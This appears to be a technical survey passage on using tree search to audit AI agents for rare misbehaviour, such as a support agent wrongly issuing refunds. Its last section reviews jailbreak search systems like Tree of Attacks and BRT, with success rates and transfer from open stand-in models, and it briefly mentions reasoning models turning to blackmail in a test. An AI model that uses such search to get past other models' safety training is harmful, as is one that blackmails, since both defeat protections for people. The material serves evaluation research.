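A Go player on a 9×9 board has at most 81 points to choose from, but the number of messages a customer might write has no practical limit, so a search that tried every option once before repeating any would never get past the first turn. Conversation searches therefore ask a model for a short list of candidate messages. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) samples a fixed number of candidate steps from the model and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The rescaled probabilities also serve as the prior for PUCT.

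A fixed list limits the search to the messages on it. If the auditor proposes five messages and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the gift card, the list has about a 0.5% chance of including it, and further visits to the same five messages don't improve that chance. Progressive widening lets the list grow with the number of visits. A common form allows at most C · n^α candidates at a node with n visits, where α lies between 0 and 1. With C = 1 and α = 0.5, the node has one candidate at first, two after four visits and ten after 100. After 10,000 visits, the 100 candidates would have only a 9.5% chance of including the gift card. Widening gives the proposing model more chances, but it can't make up for a model that keeps suggesting similar messages.

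Randomness is another difficulty, because the same message to the refund agent can lead to a promise on one run and a refusal on the next, whereas a move in Go always leads to the same position. Most work on tree search with language models avoids this problem. According to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent planning methods treat the text itself as the environment, so adding a reasoning step always gives one next state. An auditor, however, needs several samples of the agent's reply before it can judge a message.

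A closed-loop search saves each of these replies as part of a node, so later visits continue from the same words. An open-loop search saves only the sequence of planned actions and generates the replies again on each visit. Yu, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning*, chose an open-loop search for a chatbot that asks people to donate to a charity, because they were concerned that one improbable saved reply would distort everything below it in the tree. To reduce model calls, their program reuses a small cache of replies at each node. Of the components they tested, the open-loop design made the largest contribution to the chatbot's persuasiveness.

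For an evaluator, though, the improbable reply may be the most useful one to save. A closed-loop search can save the refund agent's rare promise of an exception and continue from it, while an open-loop search without a cache can't, because it draws a new reply on every visit. But repeated visits to the promise make the customer's message look more effective than it is, unless the program corrects for how rarely the agent makes it.

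Saving replies also keeps the search from turning into plain sampling. Kocsis and Szepesvári warn that selective sampling loses its advantage when the search rarely revisits a state. Free-form replies are almost never identical unless they are very short, so a conversation search rarely returns to a state unless it resumes from a saved prefix.

The target model also differs from a Go opponent in that it has no goal opposed to the auditor's. In a two-player game, one side wants a high score and the other a low one, so Kocsis and Szepesvári reverse the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes. The refund agent, even when it refuses a request, samples its reply rather than looking for the one worst for the auditor, and the program averages over the replies. A Go player can drop a move that has one strong answer, because a good opponent will find it, but an auditor has no reason to drop a message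 that the agent refuses 99 times out of 100 if the remaining reply leads to a refund.

Rare success is harder to work around. Wei and colleagues describe MCTS as well suited to tasks whose scores are noisy, sparse or available only at the end. That holds if some scores above zero arrive within the budget. The settings they list as typical for mathematics use 16 to 128 continuations. If a behaviour has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per continuation, a search with 128 continuations has about a 1.3% chance of seeing it at least once. Until the behaviour appears, every mean score is zero, so UCT sends the next visit to the turn with the fewest visits. Spreading visits evenly in this way can be worse than plain sampling if the auditor's usual choice of messages was already more likely to elicit the behaviour.

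Each step also requires a model call. To tune Crazy Stone's backup rule, Coulom ran 524,288 simulations from each of 1,500 Go positions. Yu and colleagues needed 18 seconds for 5 simulations of a charity conversation and 740 seconds for 50. At the slower rate, 524,288 simulations would take about 90 days. Newer models and parallel calls shorten the wait, but the evaluator still pays for every call. Very small searches may also achieve little. ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the planned replies to its own unplanned ones 50.7% of the time after 5 simulations and 59.3% after 50.

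MCTS can save calls to the language model by not simulating text. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) converts a conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Small models trained on recorded conversations then predict how each reply will change the vector and what reward will follow. MCTS runs on the vectors, and the language model only proposes the candidate replies. The method planned 70 times faster than conventional simulation. It was designed to choose a chatbot's replies and would probably miss rare behaviours, such as an improper refund, because recorded conversations contain few or no examples for the small models to learn from.

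### Beam search, best-first search and sequential halving

Beam search advances several conversations together, one turn at a time, whereas Petri's depth-first auditor follows a single conversation. With a beam of three and four candidate messages per conversation, the program produces 12 new prefixes at each turn after the first, scores them, keeps the best three and deletes the rest. A five-turn search requires 52 replies from the target model, a number the evaluator knows in advance.

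The deletions are permanent, which Coulom considers dangerous. Earlier Go programs that kept only the best-looking moves could discard a good one because of an inaccurate score. A move may look poor until the program finds the right follow-up. In the refund test, a customer might mention the gift card early and receive a neutral answer. If the judge rates that answer below three friendlier ones, the beam drops the conversation before the customer has asked for a refund.

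Best-first search keeps every saved prefix in one list and extends the one with the highest score, whatever its depth. It can return to the gift-card conversation if continuations of the friendlier ones score lower. However, its basic form scores each prefix only once and has no exploration bonus, so a prefix scored too low stays near the bottom of the list and may never be sampled again. MCTS reduces this risk by counting visits and favouring less-visited branches, but it uses repeated samples on branches that may be worthless.

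Sequential halving is a simpler way to allocate a fixed budget of simulations. The program divides the budget into equal rounds, shares each round evenly among the remaining candidates and removes the worse half after each round. Ugadiarov and colleagues give an example with 8 candidates and 24 simulations. Each candidate first gets one simulation, then the best four get two more each, and the best two of those get another four each. The two finalists therefore get seven simulations each, compared with one for each candidate removed after the first round.

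Gumbel sampling decides which candidates enter. The program adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each candidate's prior and takes the candidates with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing candidates according to their priors without drawing any twice. During the halving, the program adds each candidate's estimated value, multiplied by at least 50, to its sum. After the opening round, a lead of 0.1 in value makes up for a prior about 160 times smaller.

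Sequential halving is designed to make a good final choice, whereas the bandit rule behind UCT favours high scores during the search. Coulom had already noticed that this bandit objective doesn't match the purpose of a search, since trying bad moves does no harm as long as the program selects a good one at the end. Domshlak and Feldman similarly argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice when an agent plans each decision as it comes.

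Sequential halving can work against an evaluator who needs only one example of the behaviour. Suppose that one of eight equally likely messages leads to an improper refund in 10% of continuations and the other seven never do. If the judge gives no partial credit, sequential halving with 24 simulations finds a refund about 25% of the time, while dividing them evenly, three per message, finds one about 27% of the time. Until a simulation finds a refund, every message scores zero, so the early rounds of halving remove half the messages at random.

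### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Ugadiarov and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero-style search improves as its budget grows. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A second network, built on the same model, estimated the value of unfinished solutions. The search used PUCT to choose among whole lines of reasoning.

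ReSCALE replaces PUCT at the root with Gumbel sampling and sequential halving. Below the root, it chooses steps so that each step's share of visits follows a mixture of its prior and its estimated value. The language model and its training stay the same. The table gives accuracy averaged over several search settings.

| Task | Tokens per problem | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
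| GSM8K | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24 | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24 | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24 | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

At the largest budget on GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search did no better than generating 32 complete solutions and using the value network to pick one, which scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. When Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers, they found that the search had put most of its visits into a few steps. Larger budgets made the imbalance worse, and the program tended to select the most visited step even when a less visited one might have been better.

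ReSCALE reached 60.1% on GSM8K with 50 simulations. Removing sequential halving lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

The evidence is stronger for GSM8K than for Game24, where the baseline's drop of 1.4 points is not much larger than the variation between settings. ReSCALE improves steadily only on average. Between the medium and large budgets, its best single setting fell from 60.2% to 59.7% on GSM8K and stayed at 85.9% on Game24.

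The decline would not carry over directly to a search for a single example of a behaviour. A reasoning search has to submit one answer, so it can find a correct solution and still submit a wrong one, whereas an auditor that has recorded an improper refund keeps the transcript whatever happens later in the search. The imbalance in visits would still matter, because the search would use up its budget on a few favoured messages and barely explore the others.

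### What the convergence guarantees assume

Kocsis and Szepesvári gave what they believed was a proof that UCT eventually finds the best action. Their theorem covers decision problems with a maximum length D, a fixed number of actions in each state and rewards between 0 and 1, and the program must multiply the exploration bonus by D. They concluded that, under these conditions, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit.

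Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the proof incomplete. It assumed that average rewards settle around their expected values very quickly. It also assumed a form of independence that does not hold in a tree, where the rewards reaching a node depend on earlier choices further down. They repaired the result by replacing the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to N^(1/4) / n^(1/2), which grows faster for neglected branches. PUCT's bonus has a similar form, with N^(1/2) / n.

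The repaired proof covered environments where an action always has the same result. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended it to random results, with finitely many actions and next states, fixed probabilities and a fixed length, and illustrated it on FrozenLake, a toy game on a 16-square grid. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) gives a guarantee for random results and a continuous range of actions. These proofs also depend on the quantity that the program backs up. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which replaces the mean with a measure of risk, needed a separate analysis because that measure does not add up across samples as a mean does.

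A conversation can meet some of these conditions. The evaluator can fix the number of turns, keep the model and its sampling settings unchanged, and scale the judge's scores to between 0 and 1. If the length of replies is limited, the number of possible replies is finite, but still too large for any search to sample more than a tiny fraction of them. The guarantee also covers only the actions in the tree. If the auditor never proposes the gift-card message, the search can only converge to the best of the other messages.

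The required number of simulations is the larger obstacle. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis, the bound on the number of visits to an inferior action grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in value between that action and the best one. Reducing the difference tenfold makes the bound 100 times larger. For rare behaviours the differences are tiny, because even the best message may have a value close to zero. The theorem's bonus adds to the problem because it sets c to √2 times the conversation length, or about 7.1 for five turns. With scores near zero, a search with that constant would spread its visits almost evenly under any realistic budget. A smaller constant makes the search more selective but gives up the guarantee.

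Convergence can also be extremely slow when early scores favour the wrong branches. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a chain of D decisions. At each one, the program can stop and collect a reward or continue. The reward for stopping starts just below 1 and shrinks at every step, but continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. The equivalent in the refund test would be a conversation in which the agent sounds less and less accommodating until it issues the refund. Each step along the correct path lowers the average score, so UCT keeps returning to the early exits.

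The number of simulations UCT needs to first reach the end of the chain grows as a tower of nested exponentials in D. Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the original proof and showed that AlphaZero's rule is also very slow in the worst case, with two nested exponentials. By their corrected argument, UCT needs more than 70 trillion simulations for a chain of 16 decisions. A tree with 16 two-way choices has only 65,536 paths, so trying each path once would be far faster.

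Kocsis and Szepesvári's experiments were much more favourable. On random game trees, UCT found the correct move after roughly B^(D/2) simulations, where B is the number of moves at each point and D is the depth of the tree. With 8 moves and a depth of 8, it needed about 4,000 simulations, while the tree had nearly 17 million complete paths. But in those trees, every finished game gave an informative result, and each move always led to the same position.

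Audit conversations are often short enough to avoid the worst of the chain problem. Five two-way decisions give only 32 paths, so an auditor could try them all, but one try per path isn't enough when the replies are random. If the correct path ends in an improper refund once in 100 attempts, trying all 32 paths equally often takes about 3,200 conversations on average to produce one.

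## Estimating a branch's value from sampled continuations

Every rule for steering a tree search needs an estimate of how promising each saved prefix is. The most direct way to get one is to continue the conversation from the prefix several times, score each result and take the mean:

V̂(s) = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₘ) / m

Here s is the prefix and m is the number of continuations. If the refund agent issues an improper refund in 3 of 20 continuations, the estimate is 0.15. When the only score is a yes or no at the end, the true value V is the probability of the behaviour from that point on. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from V, is

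√(V(1 − V) / m)

or about 0.08 in this example. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, even when m is 1. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

A branch's value cannot feasibly be calculated exactly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the value of an unfinished text is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, and GPT-2 Small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10^47 continuations of just ten tokens. At the start of a conversation, the value is the overall rate of the behaviour, so computing it exactly would already solve the original problem.

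A branch's value depends on how the conversation is continued, so an evaluator who compares two branches has to keep the auditor, the sampling settings and the length the same for both. A lower temperature can make the agent's unusual replies rarer, and a limit of three more turns excludes refunds that come in the fourth. If the auditor reads earlier continuations before it writes the next one, its strategy changes between continuations, and the mean is not the branch's value under any single strategy.

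### When every continuation comes back clean

Sampling error matters most when values are small. If two branches of the refund conversation have values of 0.01 and 0.05, then with 20 continuations each, the weaker branch produces no refund 82% of the time and the better one produces none 36% of the time. The better branch gets the higher estimate only 57% of the time. The two tie 36% of the time, usually at zero, and the weaker branch looks better 7% of the time.

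| Continuations per branch | No refund seen, value 0.01 | No refund seen, value 0.05 | Standard error, value 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 0.097 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 0.049 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 0.022 |
| 140 | 24% | 0.1% | 0.018 |
| 280 | 6% | nearly 0% | 0.013 |

If the behaviour appears in 1% of continuations from one branch and 5% from another, the expected gap between the branches is 0.04. With m continuations sampled from each branch, the standard error of the measured gap is √((0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95) / m). The expected gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, when m is about 140. At that sample size, the measured gap would pass the threshold only about half the time, because it is roughly as likely to fall below its expected size as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 280 continuations of each branch.

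The usual error formula also fails when no sampled continuation produces the behaviour. Substituting the estimate of zero for V gives a standard error of zero, as if the branch's value were certain to be zero. The Wilson interval, which *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses for proportions of this kind, avoids this problem. For 0 refunds in 20 continuations, it runs from 0 to 16%. A branch with no refunds in 20 continuations could therefore be far more productive than one with a measured value of 5%.

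### Partial credit and intermediate events

A judge that gives partial credit can separate branches with far fewer samples, because every conversation provides some information, not only the few that end in a refund. Suppose the judge rates how close each conversation came to a refund, the two branches have mean ratings of 0.10 and 0.20, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.15. The difference between the means then reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 17 continuations per branch.

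However, the ratings may favour friendly conversations that never end in a refund. If the judge rates warm refusals 0.4, curt refusals 0 and refunds 1, a branch with only warm refusals averages 0.4. It ranks above a branch with a refund in one conversation out of 20 and curt refusals in the rest, which averages 0.05. Taking more samples would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

Counting an intermediate event has a similar advantage. Suppose that refunds happen only after a promise and that one promise in ten leads to a refund in every branch. Branches with values of 0.01 and 0.05 must then produce promises in 10% and 50% of continuations. About eight continuations per branch are enough for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. But the ranking depends on both assumptions. It ignores refunds that come without a promise, and it fails if the agent in the second branch makes promises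 freely and never acts on them.

Yang and colleagues deal with this problem by using a yes/no test to decide whether the event occurred and a separate graded signal only to guide the sampling towards it.

### What to pass back up the tree

Once the search has values for several branches, it uses a backup rule to combine them into a value for the prefix they share. Suppose the auditor tries three messages from the same prefix and samples ten replies to each. One reply to the first message is a promise that leads to a refund in 30% of continuations. None of the other 29 replies ever leads to a refund. The value of the shared prefix then depends heavily on which backup rule the search uses.

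| Backup rule | Value of the prefix | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over messages and replies | 0.01 | How often does a refund follow if the auditor picks one of the three messages at random? |
| Maximum over messages, mean over replies | 0.03 | How often does a refund follow if the auditor sends the best message? |
| Maximum over messages and replies | 0.30 | How often does a refund follow the best reply found so far? |

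The rule that gives a value of 0.03 is the right one for an audit, because the auditor chooses its own messages but not the agent's replies. An evaluator who reported 0.30 as the effect of the first message would overstate that effect tenfold.

Taking the maximum over replies also makes a message look better the more often the auditor tries it. If the chance of the promise is one in ten, the expected maximum is 0.03 with one sampled reply, 0.12 with five, 0.20 with ten and 0.30 with fifty. The expected mean is 0.03 in every case. Taking the maximum over the auditor's messages causes a milder bias, because it favours messages whose estimates happened to come out too high.

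The higher number is still useful for deciding where to sample next. The auditor needs 3.3 continuations on average to get a refund if it starts from the saved promise, compared with about 33 if it resends the message each time. But the auditor must recognise which of the ten replies is productive. If it can't and spreads its continuations evenly across all ten, the average chance of a refund per continuation is 3% again.

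In practice the two maxima can get mixed up. When Jao and Lampinen calculate values from recorded audits, each branch below a prefix consists of one auditor message and one sampled reply, so the maximum over branches can be high because of a lucky reply as well as a good message. They trained some predictors on the maximum and others on the mean, and searches using either kind did about equally well on the larger two of their three main target models. One explanation they offer is that each prefix had only two candidate messages, which limits how far the maximum can differ from the mean.

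In other fields, the rule depends on whether the system can choose among the sampled results. According to Wei and colleagues, tree searches for code generation typically pass back the maximum, while those for autonomous agents use the maximum of averages. A code generator needs only one good sample because it can submit whichever program passes its tests. The agent case is closer to an audit, because the searcher can't choose among the results being averaged.

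### Cutting continuations short

Running every continuation to its end takes a lot of compute, so a search may stop after a few turns and score the unfinished conversation. If the agent usually issues the refund four turns after its promise, stopping after two turns gives the promise a value close to zero. Running more continuations reduces random error but doesn't remove the error from stopping early.

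Another shortcut is to make the model give its final answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematical reasoning by a model with 14 billion parameters. They forced a final answer 100 times after each sentence of the reasoning, and also sampled 100 full continuations from each sentence. Calculations appeared to matter most when answers were forced, whereas plans and changes of mind had the largest effects with full continuations.

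Forcing an early answer can give a misleading estimate of a branch's value, because a plan may settle the answer long before the model can state it. If the model will reliably do a necessary calculation later, an answer forced before then is usually wrong, even when the full continuation would be right. Similarly, the refund agent might refuse if the auditor demanded a decision straight after the promise, even though it would have talked itself into a refund over the next three turns.

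Forced answers take much less compute than full continuations. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) uses a short forced answer to decide where to branch during training. As the reasoning gets longer, the compute for the forced answer approaches zero as a fraction of the compute for full continuations. The paper's exact guarantee covers changes in the forced answer, but not changes in the success rate of the model's own continuations, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

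Discounting is a gentler way to favour early results. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a 5% chance of a refund two turns ahead counts as 0.041, and a 6% chance five turns ahead counts as 0.035. The search would continue the first branch even though the second is more likely to produce a refund. This makes sense if turns take a lot of time or compute, but the discounted value is no longer a probability.

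Adding up scores from every turn makes the value even less like a probability. In Jao and Lampinen's equations, which use a discount of 0.9, a behaviour that the judge scores 1 on three successive turns has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 at the first of those turns. Their searches therefore favour behaviour that persists, although Jao and Lampinen measure an audit's success by its highest score. They tried no other discount. An evaluator who wants to read values as probabilities can give a single score at the end and set the discount to 1.

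### More branches or more samples per branch

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can sample a few continuations from each of many branches or more continuations from each of a few. The right balance depends on whether the evaluator wants an average over branches, a single example of the behaviour or a ranking of the branches.

For the average, let W be the mean of V(1 − V) across branches, which reflects the luck within each branch, and let D be the variance of V between branches. With b randomly chosen branches and m continuations of each, the variance of the estimated average is

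D / b + W / (b · m)

If creating a branch costs nothing, one continuation per branch is best, because the second term depends only on the total number of continuations and the first shrinks as branches are added. If a new branch costs c times as much as a continuation, the best number of continuations per branch is

m = √(c · W / D)

Suppose one opening in ten leads to a refund in 30% of continuations and the others never do. Then W is 0.021 and D is 0.0081. If a new opening takes four times as much compute as a continuation, the formula gives about three continuations per opening.

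The same example can show how to look for a single refund. These are the results with a budget equivalent to 200 continuations.

| Continuations per opening | Openings the budget covers | Chance of at least one refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70% |
| 4 | 25 | 86% |
| 10 | 14 | 76% |
| 40 | 4 | 34% |

With 40 continuations per opening, the auditor would almost certainly notice a productive opening if it sampled one, but it probably never would. Ranking branches, unlike finding a productive opening, requires many continuations per branch, sometimes more than 100, as the comparison of 0.01 with 0.05 showed. A practical compromise is to choose a branch by sequential halving, then measure its value with fresh continuations.

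Work on training shows that one sampled continuation per step can be enough when the results are averaged. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train software agents by going back to at most four steps in each recorded run, drawing a different action at each step and continuing once from there. The step's credit is the original result minus the new one, so with pass/fail tests it can only be −1, 0 or 1. The comparison is unbiased for a step chosen in advance, but their program chooses steps after seeing the whole run, which gives some kinds of step more weight than others.

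A single comparison of this kind provides almost no information about one step, but the training used 24,000 runs. With equal running time on the same hardware, the trained model solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a model trained on final results alone solved 36.7%.

### Sampled values and learned values in VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimator to train reasoning models. The standard method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. VinePPO replaces this value network with sampling. After each reasoning step, the model receives the problem and its solution so far and writes nine new endings. The share of correct endings is the value of that point. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before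 it.

The method uses the new endings only to estimate values and otherwise trains as PPO does, so the two differ only in where the values come from. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared them using models of 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems.

To check the values, they sampled 256 continuations from each point and used the success rate as the reference value. The standard error of this reference is at most about 0.03, which occurs when the value is 0.5. For the larger model on the harder problems, 70% to 90% of the sampled estimates were within 0.05 of the reference throughout training. The value network's share started lower and rose to 65%, and the network often gave high values to hopeless solutions.

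The difference was larger when the methods had to choose between alternatives. Given five possible next steps from the same point, sampling usually identified the best one, while the value network was close to chance for most of training. Yet the network explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in results, a good fit by this standard measure. A value estimate can therefore track overall difficulty well and still be of little use for choosing a branch. The network's errors grew towards the end of a solution, whereas the sampled estimates improved because the outcome depended less on chance by then.

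Sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one. Even so, the small model reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in about two thirds. Increasing the number of endings from one to three and then nine improved accuracy further.

These results support the estimator, but nine continuations would be far too few for most searches for rare behaviour. Nine results can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of 0.5, since the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy must therefore come largely from points where the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails. An estimate of zero also counts as correct for a true value of 0.01 or 0.05, so this measure misses the difference that matters in the refund test. Such errors matter less in training because they average out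 over many updates, but an auditor that drops a branch after nine clean continuations may never return to it.

### Finding the step that made the behaviour likely

After a search finds an improper refund, the evaluator can find where in the conversation it became likely by estimating the value from samples after each step and looking for jumps. The table shows true values for a conversation like the one in the earlier example, where the agent makes a promise once in 100 conversations and a promise leads to a refund once in 100 cases.

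| Step | Value after the step | Increase | Ratio to the value before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | 0.0001 | – | – |
| The agent greets the customer | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent promises to look for an exception | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| The agent states that the order qualifies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 90 |
| The agent issues the refund | 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The false statement that the order qualifies adds far more to the value than the promise does, but the two steps multiply it by about the same ratio. This ratio measures how much more common a step is in conversations that end in a refund than in all conversations that reached the same point. It is often more useful than the increase for a rare behaviour, because halving the frequency of promises would halve the number of improper refunds. But it is hard to measure at the start, where only one continuation in 10,000 ends in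 a refund on average.

Measuring fully at every step usually takes too many resources. Biologists and computer scientists who rerun evolution from saved populations have the same problem. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) recommends restarting long histories from a limited number of points and looking for large changes between them. It warns that the potential for a given outcome doesn't always rise steadily. The value of a conversation may also fall and recover, so two equal measurements don't prove that nothing important happened in between.

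Shah's Causal Agent Replay automates a related test. Its main example is a support agent that issues a refund it should have refused. The program keeps everything before a chosen step, resamples that step and runs the agent forward several times. Someone who takes the results at face value will blame the wrong steps. For example, resampling the greeting also resamples everything after it, including the agent's later promise, so the refund almost always disappears and the greeting looks responsible.

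Shah's solution is to name the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically detectable effect. In the refund conversation, redrawing the refund prevents it only 10% of the time. With 20 runs, the program would usually miss this effect and name the earlier statement that the order qualifies, but with several hundred it would name the refund. The answer therefore depends partly on the number of runs. Shah validated the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

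*Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the opposite rule and looks for the earliest step whose correction turns a failure into a success. For a rare behaviour, this rule would tend to pick the first step, since almost any new run from there avoids the refund.

A control group removes most of this problem. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a model reads a failed run by an agent in a simulated online shop and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, takes the replacement action and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action and subtracts the original action's success rate from the replacement's. A changed greeting in the refund conversation would get no credit, because the agent would also avoid the refund after its original greeting.

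Canale and Soulis use only failures that the agent repeats, meaning that it succeeds at most 20% of the time when it continues from its own action. On 62 such failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average. Forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its result by 17.1 points, which suggests that the last step is often too late to repair the failure. A success rate estimated from five continuations can change only in steps of 20 points, so these averages are more informative than the result for any one failure.

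An idea can also reappear after the evaluator has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a test scenario where blackmail was possible. For each model, they took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations from every sentence. The content of a removed sentence often reappeared later in the trace, so they kept resampling until it no longer did. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Plans to use compromising information were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

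This method separates a stated motive from the steps that affect the decision, but it uses only continuations in which an idea never returns, and these may differ from the rest in other ways. In the refund test, for example, customers may be less persistent in the conversations where the agent never repeats its promise.

Macar and colleagues used the opposite allocation to study how a model screened job applicants. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. Pooling hundreds of similar sentences can show the effect of a type of argument, even though one continuation is too few to measure the effect of a single sentence. An evaluator with many transcripts of improper refunds could pool all the promises in them the same way.

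Sometimes no feasible number of continuations is enough. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, replayed runs in which coding agents had to find the files relevant to a problem. Across 499 runs, the effects of individual steps were too weak to locate with a practical amount of sampling, and most of the uncertainty came from differences between tasks. Asking a model to read the transcript and identify the decisive step takes less compute, but the judges they tested systematically changed which step they identified as decisive when shown what happened afterwards.

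## Red-teaming systems that use tree search

Several published systems apply these search methods to red-teaming. Most look for harmful replies to requests that safety training should make the target model refuse. They report a success rate, the share of requests for which the search found at least one reply the judge counted as harmful. This rate measures how well the search works, not how often the target model produces harmful replies in normal use.

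The systems differ in what a node is, what proposes new branches, what the search simulates, how it scores the result and what it backs up the tree. Unless the baselines had the same number of calls to the target model, a higher success rate may come from extra attempts.

### Tree of Attacks

Tree of Attacks, which Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2023, searches a tree of single prompts. An attack model writes several revisions of each prompt, the target model replies once to each revision that passes a first check, and a judge model scores the replies. The search keeps the best prompts and revises them again until one works or the budget runs out. The method is a form of beam search and does not pass scores back up the tree.

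Every attempt starts from an empty context. In the refund test, such a search could therefore improve the customer's opening message, but it couldn't return to a conversation in which the agent had promised an exception and continue it.

PAIR, an earlier method, revises prompts in a similar way to Tree of Attacks but without the tree, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what branching adds. Two later papers report results for both on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates on GPT-3.5 of 50.0% for PAIR and 55.6% for Tree of Attacks, a difference of 5.6 points. *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports 41.0% and 83.5%, a difference of 42.5 points. The papers used different judges and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so neither difference is a reliable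 measure of the benefit of branching.

### Better Red Teaming and the use of a stand-in

Better Red Teaming (BRT) adds value backup. A node is still a single prompt, but it stores a visit count and a total reward. The search selects nodes with a rule much like UCT. A small model, Mistral-7B, writes the new prompts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow the instruction attached to each branch and to produce varied text.

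In their step-by-step description of the algorithm, Mistral-7B only writes candidate prompts, which a judge model and a reward formula then evaluate. They also call Mistral-7B a world model that predicts the results of actions, which suggests that it stands in for the target model during simulation, but the description includes no simulated replies from it.

The reward is 1 or more for a success and −1 for a failure, with small bonuses for new nodes and coherent prompts and a typical penalty of 0.1 per level of depth. Leaving out the bonuses, a prompt at depth d that succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of

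p − (1 − p) − 0.1 · d

A prompt at depth 1 with a 10% chance of success scores −0.9, while one at depth 5 with a 25% chance scores −1.0. The search would favour the first, even though the second is more likely to work. A penalty like this saves calls but steers the search away from behaviour that takes many steps to reach.

Chen and colleagues tested BRT on six open models and four closed ones, all now long superseded. It succeeded on 90.0% of requests with Vicuna-7B, 60.0% with GPT-3.5 and 45.1% with GPT-4 Turbo, where Tree of Attacks reached 45.6%. The researchers also tested versions of BRT with parts removed, using Vicuna-7B as the target.

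| Method | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 65.6% | 20.7 |
| Tree of Attacks | 67.5% | 16.8 |
| BRT | 90.0% | 14.1 |
| BRT without fine-tuning | 51.8% | 25.4 |
| BRT without the reward | 10.0% | 45.4 |
| BRT without MCTS | 0.0% | not given |

The last row is weaker evidence for tree search than it looks. That version succeeded less often than sending the same model the plain, unmodified requests, which worked 20.0% of the time, so it had probably lost more than its selection rule. The row without fine-tuning is more informative. That version kept the tree and the reward but fell below both older methods, so much of BRT's lead depends on the model that writes the prompts.

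The query counts don't show that the methods had equal budgets either. BRT stops when it succeeds, so a higher success rate also lowers its average query count. A fair comparison would give every method the same maximum number of calls.

Kov (Moss, 2024) uses open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. It runs MCTS on the open models to find prompts for the closed ones. Kov can read the open models' token probabilities, which lets it favour natural-sounding text. Calls to an open model can also be much cheaper, and the evaluator can save and restore the model's state exactly.

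However, the search learns its values from the stand-in, not the target model. BRT took prompts found on one model and tried them on another, and the results give an idea of how much this matters.

| Target model | Search on the target | Prompts found on Vicuna-7B | Prompts found on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 90.0% | – | 75.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.5% | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45.1% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
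| Claude 2.1 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
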